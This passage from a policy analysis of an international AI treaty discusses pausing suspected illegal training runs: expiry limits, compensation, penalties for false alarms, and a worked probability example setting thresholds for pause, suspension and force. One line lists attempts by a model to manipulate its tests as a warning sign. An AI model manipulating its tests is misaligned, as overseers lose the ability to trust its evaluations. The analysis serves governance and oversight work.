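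Automatic expiry is the simplest protection. A pause could end after ten days unless inspectors showed that they had made progress and still had grounds for suspicion. Under the earlier assumptions, a ten-day pause does 2 units of harm instead of 5. OpenAI's September pause had no such limit, since the company said it would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards. That is reasonable when a company controls its own pause, but a country would be unwise to give a rival the same discretion. The pause should not expire if the owner obstructs the inspectors, because a violator would then wait out the ten days.

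The members could pay into a common fund that compensates the owner of any paused run that turns out to be legal for its financial loss. The pause would cost just as much overall, but the governments that benefit from the agreement would pay for it instead of an innocent company. Compensation would also make complying more attractive, which helps deterrence. A fund that could pay $500 million for a single mistake would need large contributions, so the members would have a reason to keep chips serving customers during a pause.

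Money is a poor remedy for lost time or exposed secrets. To keep the accused country from falling behind, the agreement could require the accuser to pause a comparable run for as long as the suspected one is stopped. A rival would then gain nothing from a false alarm. However, each pause would stop two runs instead of one, and a country with no comparable run would have nothing to pause. Secrets are harder to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the concern in some other way. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors are to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but they would still have seen the rest.

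Both the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties allow penalties for abusive requests. Under the test-ban treaty, the council could make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council. An AI agreement should have similar penalties, but it must distinguish an abusive request from an honest mistake. Suppose that a rival gains 3 units by stopping an innocent run, and that the council would recognise a fabricated alarm 80 per cent of the time. A penalty of 3.75 units would then remove the incentive. But if the penalty applied to every alarm that proved wrong, an honest government that saw a 17 per cent chance of a violation would face an expected penalty of about 3.1 units, and it might not raise the alarm. The council should therefore judge each request by the evidence the government had when it made it, even if inspectors later found nothing.

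Wagman would have members agree in advance on warning signs that require specified work to slow or pause, such as an unusual increase in computing or attempts by a model to manipulate its tests. This would leave governments less room to invent a reason for a pause. It would also give a violator a list of signs to avoid, so members would still need a way to act on unforeseen evidence.

### A case with 90 days left

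This example, also with invented numbers, shows how the response can change as evidence arrives. A missed violation does 100 units of harm. A mistaken pause does 5, a mistaken suspension 50, and a mistaken attack 500. When the first sign of a violation appears, 90 days of breakout time remain. The accused government keeps postponing the one check that would settle the matter, so it is always another 30 days away.

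Before the first sign of a violation, the other parties put the chance of one at 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. On day 0, network sensors detect traffic that is 20 times as likely during a prohibited run as at a compliant site. The odds become 20 to 99, a 17 per cent chance. On day 15, the government's explanation does not match its power records, which multiplies the odds by five. On day 30, an engineer's account multiplies them by three. These calculations assume the three pieces of evidence are independent.

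| Day | Probability of a violation | Days left | Pause threshold | Suspension threshold | Force threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 90 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 15 | 50% | 75 | 11% | 56% | 93% |
| 30 | 75% | 60 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The parties should order a pause on day 0. The suspected party will turn out to be innocent five times out of six, but a mistaken pause does little harm. The expected harm from pausing is 0.83 × 5, or about 4.2 units, while the expected harm from waiting for the check is 0.17 × (30/90) × 100, or about 5.6 units.

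Once inspectors confirm that the chips have stopped, the parties can wait for proof before doing anything else. They need the other two thresholds only if the government refuses the pause or if they suspect a site that inspectors cannot see. In either case, the evidence justifies suspending chip supply on day 30 but never justifies force, even though the formula makes force easier to justify by assuming that attacking a real violator does no harm.

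With only 45 days left at the start, the suspension threshold would fall to 33 per cent by day 15, below the probability of 50 per cent, so the parties should suspend supplies 15 days earlier than in the main case. But if a suspension took 20 days to have any effect, the threshold on day 15 would be 60 per cent, and by day 30 a suspension would come too late. The parties would never have enough proof while a suspension could still work, so they would have to rely on the pause or prepare a faster response before any dispute began.

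The result for force depends heavily on the assumed harm from a missed violation. If that figure were 10,000 instead of 100, the formula would allow an attack on day 0 at a 17 per cent probability of a violation, unless the agreement set a fixed minimum standard of proof for irreversible responses.

The starting suspicion matters just as much for the pause. If the parties began at 0.1 per cent, the same evidence would bring them to only 2 per cent on day 0, 9 per cent on day 15 and 23 per cent on day 30, so they should wait until day 30 to order even a pause. Two governments that started from 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent could therefore spend a month disagreeing about whether to pause a run, the mildest way to stop it, unless they had agreed beforehand that any evidence at least 20 times as likely under a violation as under compliance would trigger a short pause.
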